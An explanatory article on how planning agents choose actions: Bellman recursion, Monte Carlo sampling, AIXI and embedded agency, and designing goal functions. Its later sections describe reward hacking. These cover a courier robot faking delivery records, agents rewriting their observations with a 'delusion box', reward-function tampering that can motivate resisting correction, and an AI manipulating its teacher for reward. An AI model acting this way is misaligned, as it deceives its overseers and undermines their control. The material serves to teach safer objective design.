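# How planning agents choose actions: goal functions, Monte Carlo search and the limits of a fixed objective

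## What a planning agent is made of

A planning agent is a computer system that chooses its actions by predicting what each would lead to, scoring the predicted outcomes, and taking the action that scores best. Programs that play chess and Go work this way, and engineers use the same idea to steer robots.

Every planning agent has a world model, a goal function and a search procedure. The world model predicts what follows an action; it can be a set of rules, a simulator or a trained neural network. The goal function assigns a number to each predicted outcome or whole course of events, and higher is better. The search procedure picks which possible futures to examine, because there are nearly always too many to examine them all. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* similarly divides a decision into what the agent can do, what it believes and observes, and what it prefers. It also shows why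 the preferences have to include trade-offs. An agent whose only goal was to minimise its chance of injury in a car accident would never get into a car, or even walk down a sidewalk.

A courier robot has one parcel to deliver. Its goal function is simple, with a value of 1 if the parcel arrives on time and 0 if it doesn't. The robot can leave the depot by the bridge, by the main road or over the hills. The parcel arrives on time with probability 0.6 by the main road and 0.3 over the hills. The bridge leads to a junction where the robot has to choose again. If it turns left, the parcel arrives on time with probability 0.9, and if it turns right, with probability 0.1.

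The robot works in a loop. It predicts where each available action could lead, scores the results, takes the best first action, observes what actually happened, and plans again from there. *Efficient Planning under Uncertainty with Macro-actions* (2014) describes this cycle for an agent that looks many steps ahead but carries out only the first step before replanning. If the robot crosses the bridge and finds the left turn closed, it can plan again without that option, whereas a fixed list of instructions would be useless. Observing the outcome also shrinks the search. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out that the agent can discard every branch that began with an outcome that did not occur.

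The alternative to planning is to react without looking ahead. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. A courier with the stored policy "bridge, then left" needs no predictions while it drives. A planning agent also has a policy, since each situation still leads to some action, but it works out that action on the spot. Hanna's lecture slides for the University of Wisconsin–Madison contrast slow deliberation before a decision with methods that use no model and choose immediately. The better approach depends on the task. *Integrating Planning and Execution in Stochastic Domains* (2013) suggests cutting deliberation short when time is critical, perhaps down to a purely reactive strategy. *Planning with Expectation Models for Control* (2021) makes the case for planning in unfamiliar situations, where an agent must weigh actions it has never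 tried and can do so by rolling out hypothetical scenarios.

### States, rewards and values

Researchers usually write these problems as Markov decision processes. A state $s$ is a description of the situation, such as "at the depot" or "at the junction". An action $a$ is something the agent can do there. The transition probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to the next state $s'$. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include any information about the past that still matters.

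A reward $r$ is a number that the agent collects at each step. The return is the total of the rewards along one course of events:

$$G = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$ a reward counts the same whenever it comes. The return is the goal function in this framework, so Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's aim as finding a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards.

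The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return for an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The same state can have different values under different policies. For example, the bridge has a value of 0.1 for a courier that always turns right at the junction and 0.9 for one that always turns left.

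The best achievable values, which carry a star, obey a recursion called the Bellman optimality equation. *Improving the performance of Learned Controllers in Behavior Trees* (2023) gives it in one line, which splits naturally into two:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s') \,\big]$$

$$V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

The first line averages over the possible random outcomes, and the second takes the maximum over the agent's possible actions. Each value depends on the values one step later, so the calculation starts at the last step and works backward.

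For the courier, this calculation takes a few seconds. We set $\gamma = 1$ because the score already accounts for lateness. At the junction, turning left has action value 0.9 and turning right has 0.1, so the junction's state value is 0.9, the larger of the two. Crossing the bridge earns no immediate reward and always leads to the junction, so at the depot the bridge also has action value 0.9, compared with 0.6 for the main road and 0.3 for the hills. The robot should therefore take the bridge and turn left.

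A poorly chosen discount can make the robot take the worse road. If $\gamma = 0.5$, the value of the bridge route falls to 0.45 because it takes two decisions, while the main road takes one and stays at 0.6. The robot chooses the main road whenever $\gamma$ is below $2/3$.

### What exact planning costs

The courier's problem has four possible journeys. A problem with 10 actions and 3 chance outcomes for each has 30 possible continuations after one step and $30^8$, or about 656 billion, after eight. A computer that checked a million sequences per second would need seven and a half days to choose one action by looking eight steps ahead, and about 228 days by looking nine steps ahead. *Efficient Planning under Uncertainty with Macro-actions* gives the tree's general growth rate as the number of actions times the number of possible observations, all raised to the power of the horizon, which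 is how many steps ahead the agent looks.

Many action sequences pass through the same states, so an agent can save computation by storing each state's value after computing it once. This is dynamic programming, and *Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026) notes that it solves discrete planning problems exactly in polynomial time. But that time is polynomial in the number of states, which grows quickly. A van with 40 parcels has about 1.1 trillion combinations of delivered and undelivered parcels, even without counting the van's location.

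Sampling removes that dependence. Instead of listing every possible next state, the agent draws a few at random from a simulator and averages over those. In Sparse Sampling, an algorithm that Kearns, Mansour and Ng published in 2002, the planner draws a fixed number $C$ of next states for every action at every node. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) writes out its recursion, which is the Bellman equation with the exact average replaced by a sample average:

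$$\hat Q_d(s,a) = r(s,a) + \frac{\gamma}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \hat V_{d-1}(s'_i)$$

Here $d$ is the number of steps still to look ahead, and $\hat V_{d-1}$ is again the maximum over actions. The computation required no longer depends on the number of states in the world, but it still grows exponentially with the horizon, so sampling alone doesn't make long horizons practical for a planner that treats every branch alike. *Graph Sparse Sampling* reports that no method with only a black-box simulator can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case.

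Sampling of this kind is a Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity by running a random process many times and averaging the results. Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, had the idea in 1946 while convalescing and playing solitaire. In his recollection, printed in Eckhardt (1987), he had spent a lot of time trying to calculate the chance of winning a game of Canfield solitaire, and wondered whether it would be more practical to play a hundred games and count the wins. He took the idea to John von Neumann, who in March 1947 outlined a calculation of how neutrons spread through fissile material. Von Neumann estimated that ENIAC, an early electronic computer, could follow 100 neutrons through 100 collisions each in about five hours. Their colleague Nicholas Metropolis suggested the name because Ulam had an uncle who borrowed money from relatives when he "just had to go to Monte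 Carlo". In *The Beginning of the Monte Carlo Method*, Metropolis (1987) adds that Enrico Fermi had used the same approach in Rome in the early 1930s, with a small mechanical adding machine, but never published it.

### AIXI, a planning agent without limits

The courier's designers gave it the right probabilities. An agent in an unknown world has to learn them, and in 2000 Marcus Hutter proposed a definition of the best possible agent for that case, which he called AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice of action in one line:

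$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The agent acts in cycles, where $k$ is the current cycle and $m$ is the agent's last. In each cycle, the agent takes an action $a$, then receives an observation $o$ and a reward $r$.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a computer program that represents a hypothesis about how the environment works, and $U$ is a universal machine, which can run any program. The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs that, given the agent's actions, would output exactly this series of observations and rewards. The past part of the series is what the agent actually received, so the agent learns only by eliminating programs that don't reproduce it. The program's length in bits is $\ell(q)$, and the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ favours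 short programs, so a program ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. Together, the weighted programs are AIXI's world model.

The expression in square brackets is the undiscounted return, which serves as the goal function. The alternating maxima and sums are the search. Like the Bellman recursion, they take a maximum wherever the agent chooses and an average wherever the environment responds, and they continue to cycle $m$. The $\arg\max$ at the far left then selects the action with the highest expected return.

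AIXI receives its reward from outside, as part of what it perceives, so the designers control the score only as long as they control that channel. Hutter himself lists questions that an AIXI robot released into society would raise, including whether it might manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats AIXI as the upper bound on intelligence, where intelligence means expected reward over all computable environments and tasks, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. This claim is weak evidence because it is true by definition. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call the corresponding optimality result fairly trivial, since it more or less restates AIXI's definition.

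Their larger objections concern what the definition assumes. AIXI is not computable. Hutter calls it "only limit-computable", meaning that a program can output a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but can never tell that it has settled. Approximations that use sampling can be run. Demski and Garrabrant object to how AIXI gets its results, not to its being an idealised model that nobody can run. AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable environments, so it is always bigger than any world it considers. It can represent every possible world and rule them out one by one. A real agent is part of its world and much smaller than it, and the true world may not be among the agent's hypotheses. If the true world is missing from AIXI's hypotheses, its predictions are still almost as good as those of any computable predictor, but the known guarantees about its actions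 no longer apply.

The other objection is that AIXI stands apart from the world it models. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to someone playing a video game, who sees the screen, presses the buttons and never has to wonder whether the game contains the player. The player can treat the game as a function from actions to results, and it is clear what maximising that function means. An agent inside its world has no such function, because the action it takes is itself a fact about the world, which the agent may be able to predict.

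They illustrate the problem with a choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill, for an agent whose only goal is money. If the agent knows it will take the ten, then taking the five has probability zero, and the expected return given that action is zero divided by zero. They also describe a worse case, in which a program with access to its own code searches for proofs about what each choice would earn, and takes the five. By Löb's theorem, a result about systems that reason over their own proofs, the program can prove that taking the five earns five dollars and that taking the ten earns nothing, though the claim about the ten is true only because the program never takes it.

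Leaving a courier robot's own processor out of its world model hardly matters when there is only one robot, because the chance of being on time after a left turn is the same either way. But if two hundred couriers with identical software work in the same city, each computes a 0.9 chance of being on time by taking the bridge, using a model that treats traffic as independent of its own decision. All two hundred then arrive at the bridge at the same time.

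Hutter has since taken up the problem with Wyeth in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They call the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and test the most direct repair, which is to predict the agent's actions and percepts with a single distribution. They prove that the repaired predictor can fail to learn even an environment that only repeats the agent's last action back to it. However, an adversary chooses the actions in their proof, and they do not know whether the agent's own choices would ever cause the failure. They view reflective AIXI more favorably. Its hypotheses include machines as powerful as itself, so the agent can model itself.

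In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build on the same construction. Their agents predict their own actions along with everything else, and treat what they are about to do as evidence about what similar agents will do. Two identical copies therefore cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas both would defect under standard game theory. This reasoning might also keep two hundred couriers from meeting on one bridge. It does not make the planning problem smaller, and Wyeth and Hutter concede that reflective AIXI still needs unlimited computation.

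## Writing the goal function

AIXI receives its reward from outside, so its definition leaves open what the reward should measure. The designers of a real planning agent have to decide that, and they can go wrong in defining what they want or in measuring it. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) treats these as separate stages of building an AI system and gives the example of a tool that proves inequalities. Its designers defined the task badly if the tool correctly proves a weaker statement than the mathematician intended, and they measured its performance badly if it passes most of its tests only because they are short template problems. A content recommender can have both faults if nobody has defined what it means to benefit users and the company counts the minutes they spend on the platform instead.

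### What the function scores

A goal function can depend on the final state alone. A chess program's goal function needs only the result of the game, and the courier robot's is almost as simple, giving a score of 1 if the parcel arrives on time. Functions like these are short and easy to check. But two journeys that end in the same state get the same score, even if the robot drove through a flower bed on one of them.

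A goal function of the whole history can distinguish between journeys that end in the same state. Designers can get the same effect by recording past events in the state, such as whether the agent has driven through a flower bed. This makes the planning problem bigger, because each yes-or-no fact added to the state can double the number of states.

Most planning algorithms use a reward at each step because the Bellman recursion adds up the total one step at a time. The courier might earn 1 for the delivery and lose 0.01 for every minute on the road. Some tasks are harder to divide into rewards for each step. If the robot must visit every street at least once, it earns a reward for a street only on the first visit, so the state again has to include which streets it has visited.

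Some outcomes are easier to show than to describe. Designers can photograph a parcel on a doorstep and have the agent score each plan by how closely its predicted camera image matches the photograph. But if the agent measures the match by the squared difference in pixel brightness, an empty doorstep in the same light as the photograph can score better than a delivered parcel in shadow. For example, a parcel might cover 100 pixels of a 100-by-100 image and differ from the doorstep behind it by 100 levels of brightness. Removing the parcel adds $100 \times 100^2$, or 1 million, to the squared difference. A faint shadow that darkens a quarter of the image by 30 levels adds $2{,}500 \times 30^2$, or 2.25 million. Comparing features that a trained network extracts from the images can help, but then the goal depends on which features the network learned to extract.

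### How scores add up over time

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, and one 500 steps away by less than 0.01. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 here, so engineers often describe 0.99 as a horizon of about 100 steps.

The discount applies per step, so its effect over a given time depends on how long a step is. Suppose the courier makes a decision every minute with $\gamma = 0.99$, so that a delivery one hour away counts for 0.55 of its full reward. If an engineer changes the controller to decide every second but leaves the discount alone, the same delivery is 3,600 steps away and counts for about $2 \times 10^{-16}$, so almost any small reward nearby outweighs it. To keep the old behaviour, the engineer has to raise the discount to $0.99^{1/60}$, or about 0.99983.

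Designers can avoid the problem by setting $\gamma = 1$, but then the total reward may be infinite. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on reward design, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the usual conditions for leaving out the discount. There must be an end state that the agent can't leave and where it receives no more reward, and every policy must reach that state with probability 1.

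A fixed penalty per step is another way to make the agent hurry, but it can also make the agent avoid the task. If a delivery is worth 10 and each minute subtracts 1, a 15-minute trip has a return of −5. A robot that can end its shift at any time gets a higher return by ending it immediately, without leaving the depot.

### How to rank gambles

The courier can't choose outcomes directly. It chooses among gambles, such as a 0.9 chance of being on time and a 0.1 chance of something worse. In 1947 von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about when a single number per outcome is enough to rank all such gambles. They assumed that an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms:

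- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, it prefers $A$ to $C$.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, there is some probability $p$ at which it is indifferent between $B$ for certain and a gamble that gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise.
- Independence: if the agent prefers $A$ to $B$, it still does when the same chance of some third outcome $C$ dilutes both.

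If all four hold, there is a function $u$ that assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent weakly prefers gamble $L$ to gamble $M$ exactly when

$$\sum_x p_L(x)\,u(x) \;\ge\; \sum_x p_M(x)\,u(x)$$

Here $p_L(x)$ is the probability of outcome $x$ under the gamble $L$. The agent therefore ranks gambles by expected utility, and the utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Preferences between gambles determine the spacing of the numbers. *Utility Engineering* (2025) explains that when outcomes are certain, any other numbers in the same order represent the preferences equally well.

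The spacing between utilities can change which road the courier should take, even if the order of the outcomes stays the same. Suppose the bridge has a 0.9 chance of an on-time delivery but otherwise the parcel is lost, while the main road has a 0.6 chance of an on-time delivery and otherwise the parcel is late. Let being on time have utility 1 and losing the parcel 0. To find the utility of "late", the designers ask the customer what chance of an on-time delivery, with the parcel otherwise lost, would be as good as a certain late delivery. If the answer is 0.7, then "late" has utility 0.7. The bridge has an expected utility of 0.9, and the main road has $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.88$, so the bridge is better. If the answer is 0.8, the main road has an expected utility of 0.92 and is the better choice.

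The theorem assumes the axioms, so it gives no reason to accept them. The usual argument for them is a money pump. An agent that prefers van $A$ to van $B$, $B$ to $C$, and $C$ to $A$ will pay a euro for each swap. After three swaps it has the van it started with and three euros less. However, *There are no coherence theorems* stresses that money-pump arguments are not theorems and need substantive assumptions about the agent. It considers a crucial assumption in the argument for completeness likely to be false.

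Completeness is a strong demand, because a designer may be unable to rank a broken vase against a frightened dog. That differs from finding them equally bad. If they were equal, making the dog slightly less frightened would make that outcome the better one, but often the designer still can't rank them. Continuity implies that no outcome is infinitely bad, which some designers dislike. It means that for any accident, however terrible, there is some probability small enough that the robot should accept it for a better chance of a punctual delivery. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for giving up both requirements. Doing so creates a practical problem for a planner, since a search that compares plans by one number needs every pair of plans to be comparable.

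### Does every agent maximise something?

Some writers on AI risk have argued from these results that an advanced AI system would not let anyone pump it for money, so it would maximise expected utility, and so it would pursue goals. In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to the last step. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his argument from the premises that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that a system can maximise a utility function without having a goal in the ordinary sense.

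Shah supports the first premise with a construction that works for any policy $\pi$. Let $h$ be the history so far and $a$ the next action, and define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ collects 1 at every step, and no other policy can do better. (If deviating once could prolong the agent's life, the function must give 0 for every step after the first deviation.) A robot that only twitches therefore maximises the utility function that rewards exactly those twitches, though it isn't pursuing anything. Nobody can exploit it.

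The *Comment* accepts the argument as technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah. She uses "goal-directed" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Her title makes a claim about a tendency, which a single counterexample such as a twitching robot can't refute.

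Training is one possible source of such a tendency. If developers grade a system on the outcomes it achieves, a policy that runs in circles gets poor grades and training removes it, even though running in circles maximizes some utility function over histories. This is a good argument, but its main premise is a fact about how people build AI systems. Shah accepts that such facts can support the conclusion. He was disputing the claim that the mathematics alone is enough.

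Critics also object that $U$ should depend only on the state of the world, not on the agent's actions. The construction then fails, because no such function fits an agent that picks $A$ over $B$ one day and $B$ over $A$ the next, from the same options, unless it gives $A$ and $B$ equal value. However, that restriction is another added assumption, and it excludes the preferences of a customer who cares how the parcel travelled as well as where it ended up.

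Shah seems to be right about the theorem, but it is still unclear how strongly training selects for systems that care about outcomes. That question matters most for systems with no written goal function. The designers of a planning agent write a goal function and build a search to maximise it. Shah expects such agents to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that people can write down has to be fairly simple.

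### Giving the search hints

A goal function that scores 1 when the robot is at the customer's door and 0 everywhere else gives the search no guidance until a simulated journey happens to reach the door. Designers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice known as reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe the classic failure in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They rewarded a simulated rider for riding towards the goal and didn't punish it for riding away. The rider circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

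Klassen reproduces the problem with four positions in a row and a goal at the end. Each move along the row has a reward of −1, and the last move, into the goal, has a reward of 100, so the direct route has a return of 97. Adding 3 to the reward for each forward move along the row raises it to 2. A step back still gives −1, so stepping forward and back gives a total of 1, and the agent can repeat this forever. With no discount, enough repetitions will outweigh any reward at the goal.

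Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides explain, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, which can be any number, and adds the following to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In Klassen's example, the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still gains a bonus of 3, but a step back now loses 3. An agent that steps forward and then back loses 2 in total, as it did before the bonus was added.

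The same cancellation happens on every path. Over a journey through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the potential at the end state is 0, the sum reduces to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. The bonus therefore shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, and the best action does not change. Klassen notes that this shift is the same for every policy, so a nearly optimal policy also remains nearly optimal.

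No other kind of bonus comes with this guarantee. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that any other change to the reward, except rescaling it, can make the agent prefer a worse policy unless the designers know more about the problem. For example, a naive progress bonus may work well in one city but make the robot go in circles in another.

The theorem allows any potential, including useless ones. The ideal choice is the optimal value $V^*(s)$, because every state then has an optimal value of 0 under the new reward, and the agent can choose the best action from the expected immediate reward alone. Nobody has $V^*$ in advance, but a rough estimate is often easy to make. One of the test problems was a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds with probability 0.8, going in a random direction otherwise. The experimenters estimated the value of a square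 as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, so a square 20 steps away got −25. They also tried half that potential, and a harder grid where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, later proved that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial action values already include the potential, so the potential acts as a first guess at the values.

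When a planner's search stops after $T$ steps, the formula leaves the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ in its total, which acts as an estimate of the return beyond that point. A good potential therefore lets a short search choose as well as a long one, but a bad one can lead to a worse choice because the guarantee covers only the full return.

### Learning a scorer from comparisons

People who can't write down what makes a delivery good can usually say which of two deliveries was better. Designers can collect many such judgments and fit a scorer to them. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each outcome a score $s$ and assumes that the probability of a person preferring $A$ to $B$ is

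$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s(A)}}{e^{s(A)}+e^{s(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(A)-s(B))}}$$

Two outcomes with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring outcome a probability of 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives it 0.88. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded judgments as probable as possible. When the scorer is a neural network, training on each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, and the adjustment is larger when the network had given the loser the higher score. The network can then score outcomes that nobody has compared.

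Suppose 88 of 100 people prefer an on-time parcel to a late one, and 95 of 100 prefer a late one to a lost one. The first result puts "on time" ahead of "late" by $\ln(88/12)$, or 2.0, and the second puts "late" ahead of "lost" by $\ln(95/5)$, or 2.9. The model then predicts that about 99 people in 100 would prefer an on-time parcel to a lost one. The designers can test this prediction by asking people to choose between those two outcomes.

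The scores measure how consistently people choose, which can differ from how much they care. Almost everyone would rather have a parcel at 10:00 than at 10:05, so a difference of a few minutes can produce a large gap in score. If all 100 people agree, the best-fitting gap is infinite and the designers have to limit it by hand. If people are evenly split on a serious question, the gap is near zero. A planner that multiplies these scores by probabilities treats them as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which comparisons between outcomes that are certain may not justify. Asking people to compare gambles as well would be a more direct way to set the spacing between scores.

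The comparisons also force an answer, because people who supply preference data generally cannot say that two options are incomparable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* raises this objection and calls the current alignment procedure "flawed from the start". A perfectly rational person who has to choose between incomparable options can look inconsistent, and the Bradley–Terry model would treat a roughly even split as a tie. The objection is serious for the broken vase and the frightened dog, but it matters little for on-time and lost parcels, which are easy to compare.

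Even perfect data leaves some ambiguity about the reward function. For example, adding 10 to every score changes none of the probabilities. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the shaping theorem to describe every change to a reward function that preserves the best policies. Ambiguity between such reward functions is harmless if the designers only want a best policy for the same task. Where it matters, the paper suggests combining different sources of data, since each can rule out reward functions that the others allow.

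### Scoring the world or the agent's signals

The courier's designers want the parcel delivered. What their computers can see is an entry in a database, which the robot creates by scanning the parcel's label and sending its location. They could write either "parcel delivered" or "delivery recorded" into the goal function. Suppose the robot is also able to scan the label at the depot and type in the customer's address:

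| Plan | Score for "delivery recorded" | Score for "parcel delivered" |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bridge, deliver, scan at the door | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Scan at the depot and type in the address | 1.0 | 0 |
| Take the bridge, deliver with a broken scanner | 0 | 0.9 |

The two functions agree when the scans are accurate. The robot that maximises recorded deliveries works well as long as its world model doesn't include typing in an address. Once the model improves enough to include that action, the search finds the second plan and the customers stop getting their parcels.

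Ring and Orseau studied an extreme version of this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined a delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them, and considered how four idealised agents would use it. A reinforcement-learning agent would show itself the highest possible reward. An agent that seeks a goal defined by its observations would fake those observations, and one that seeks correct predictions would make its observations easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would have no use for the box, because invented observations tell it nothing new about the world. These arguments assume unlimited computing power, so they show what such goal functions reward but not how soon a real system would learn to exploit them.

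In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Dewey proposed an observation-utility agent, which receives no reward from outside and so has no reward channel to seize. Instead, it has a built-in function $U$ that scores its whole history of actions and observations, and it chooses the action with the highest expected $U$. Since $U$ covers actions too, the designers can give a low score to any history in which the robot typed in an address. But they have to think of each trick beforehand, and if $U$ depends only on what the robot observes, a faked observation scores the same as a real one.

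Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) proposes that the agent first infer a model of the world from its history, then compute utility from that model. A robot that remembers scanning the label at the depot infers that the parcel is still there, and scores the plan 0 whatever the database shows. The robot can still be wrong about where the parcel is, but planning to deceive itself doesn't raise a plan's score.

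The drawback is that the designers have to specify how to find "the parcel" in a model that the agent has learned. Hibbard concedes that this requires prior assumptions about the environment and won't work in every possible environment. The score can also be wrong if the model is wrong. Levine describes a delivery drone that has a harmless goal but will set a pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the destination.

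An agent may also be able to change the goal function itself. Suppose the courier can install software that awards 1,000 points for every minute it stays parked. If $R_t$ is the reward function that will be running at step $t$ and $R_0$ is the one running now, the robot could score a plan in either of two ways:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t R_t(s_t) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_t \gamma^t R_0(s_t)$$

Installing the software is the best plan available under the left-hand sum. Under the right-hand sum, the same plan scores 0 because it leaves the van parked and the parcel undelivered. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues recommend the right-hand sum, which they call current-RF optimisation, in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). This method removes the reward for rewriting the function but does not address false inputs, which need a remedy more like Hibbard's. It can also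 give the agent a reason to resist when the designers want to correct the function.

### Checks to run before any search

Designers can find many of these faults by hand. They can write down a dozen outcomes, including bad ones, and rank them before computing their scores. For the courier, the list might include a parcel left in the rain, a parcel delivered to the wrong neighbour, a delivery with no record, a record with no delivery, a van that never left the depot, and an injured cyclist. Twelve outcomes make 66 pairs, and any pair that the scores put in the wrong order reveals a mistake that a better search would only exploit more reliably. If two outcomes get the same score but one is better, the function is missing something.

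A goal function can rank outcomes in the right order and still give them the wrong relative weights. If an on-time delivery is worth 1 and an injured cyclist −100, the robot will accept almost a 1 percent risk of injuring someone to turn a certain failure into a near-certain delivery. Few designers would knowingly agree to that, so it helps to write out the trades that the numbers imply.

The designers can add up the rewards around any cycle the robot can repeat, such as driving around the block. If the total is positive, the robot may never stop. They should also calculate the return for doing nothing, the return for ending the task as early as possible, and how much weight a reward as distant as the real delivery keeps after discounting.

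Designers can test a learned scorer by holding back some of the human comparisons and checking how often it predicts them. They should also try outcomes unlike anything in the training data, since a search may well produce some. For every sensor reading or database entry in the function, they can look for the easiest way to change it without changing what it is supposed to measure, such as a single scan at the depot in the courier example.

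## Estimating an action's value by random simulation

Once a goal function can score a course of events, the simplest way to choose an action is to try each available one $n$ times in the world model. Each time, the agent simulates taking the action, continues the simulation until the task ends, and records the score. It then takes the action with the highest average score. Researchers call this flat Monte Carlo because it compares only the first actions and builds no tree of later ones.

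If 63 of 100 simulated parcels arrive on time by the main road, the courier robot estimates that road's value at 0.63. The true value is 0.6, but the robot may not be able to look it up. Its world model could be a traffic simulator that moves cars through streets but doesn't store an on-time rate.

### How many simulations are enough

Suppose the score of one simulation has variance $\sigma^2$. The simulations are independent, so the sum of $n$ scores has variance $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, which leaves $\sigma^2/n$. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the average and the true value, is the square root of that. A score that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has variance $p(1-p)$, so

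$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the main road, the error is 0.049 after 100 simulations and 0.024 after 400. Halving the error always takes four times as many simulations.

The standard error depends on $p$, which the agent doesn't know, and it describes only the typical error. Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee for any scores between 0 and 1. Its proof starts from the fact that for any $s > 0$, the probability that the average exceeds its true value $\mu$ by $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-sn\varepsilon}$ times the expected value of $e^{s\sum_i (X_i-\mu)}$, where $X_i$ is the score of simulation $i$. Each simulation contributes a factor of at most $e^{s^2/8}$ to that expected value, so the bound is $e^{-sn\varepsilon + ns^2/8}$. It is smallest at $s = 4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Counting errors in both directions doubles it:

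$$P\big(|\bar X - \mu| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

To estimate an on-time rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the agent needs enough simulations, $n$, to satisfy $2e^{-2n(0.05)^2} \le 0.05$. This gives $n \ge \ln(40)/0.005$, or 738. The normal approximation gives at most 385, about half as many, but doesn't guarantee that confidence level.

Comparing more actions adds little to the number of simulations needed for each. Running 958 simulations per route is enough to get all three of the courier's estimates accurate to within 0.05 at once, with 95% confidence. A thousand routes would need 2,120 simulations each. When every estimate is that accurate, the chosen action's value under the simulation is at most 0.1 below the best action's.

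### What the simulation assumes about later choices

A simulated robot that crosses the bridge still has to turn left or right at the junction. The continuation policy is the rule that makes such later choices inside a simulation. The easiest policy to write picks at random. Half of the simulated robots then turn left, for a value of 0.9, and half turn right, for 0.1, so the bridge averages 0.5, while the main road still averages 0.6. The robot therefore chooses the main road, although crossing the bridge and turning left is the best plan.

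More simulations make this mistake more likely. With $n$ simulations per route, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{(0.24+0.25)/n}$, or $0.7/\sqrt{n}$, so the gap of 0.1 is $\sqrt{n}/7$ standard errors. By the normal approximation, and ignoring the hills, the robot prefers the main road in about 76% of runs with 25 simulations per route, 92% with 100, and 99.8% with 400. Extra simulations reduce the noise, but the mistake comes from the assumption about the turn. That assumption is false even for the robot itself, which would simulate both turns and go left if it reached the junction.

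An imperfect continuation policy can fix this. If it turns left with probability $q$, the bridge averages $0.1 + 0.8q$, which beats the main road whenever $q$ is above 0.625.

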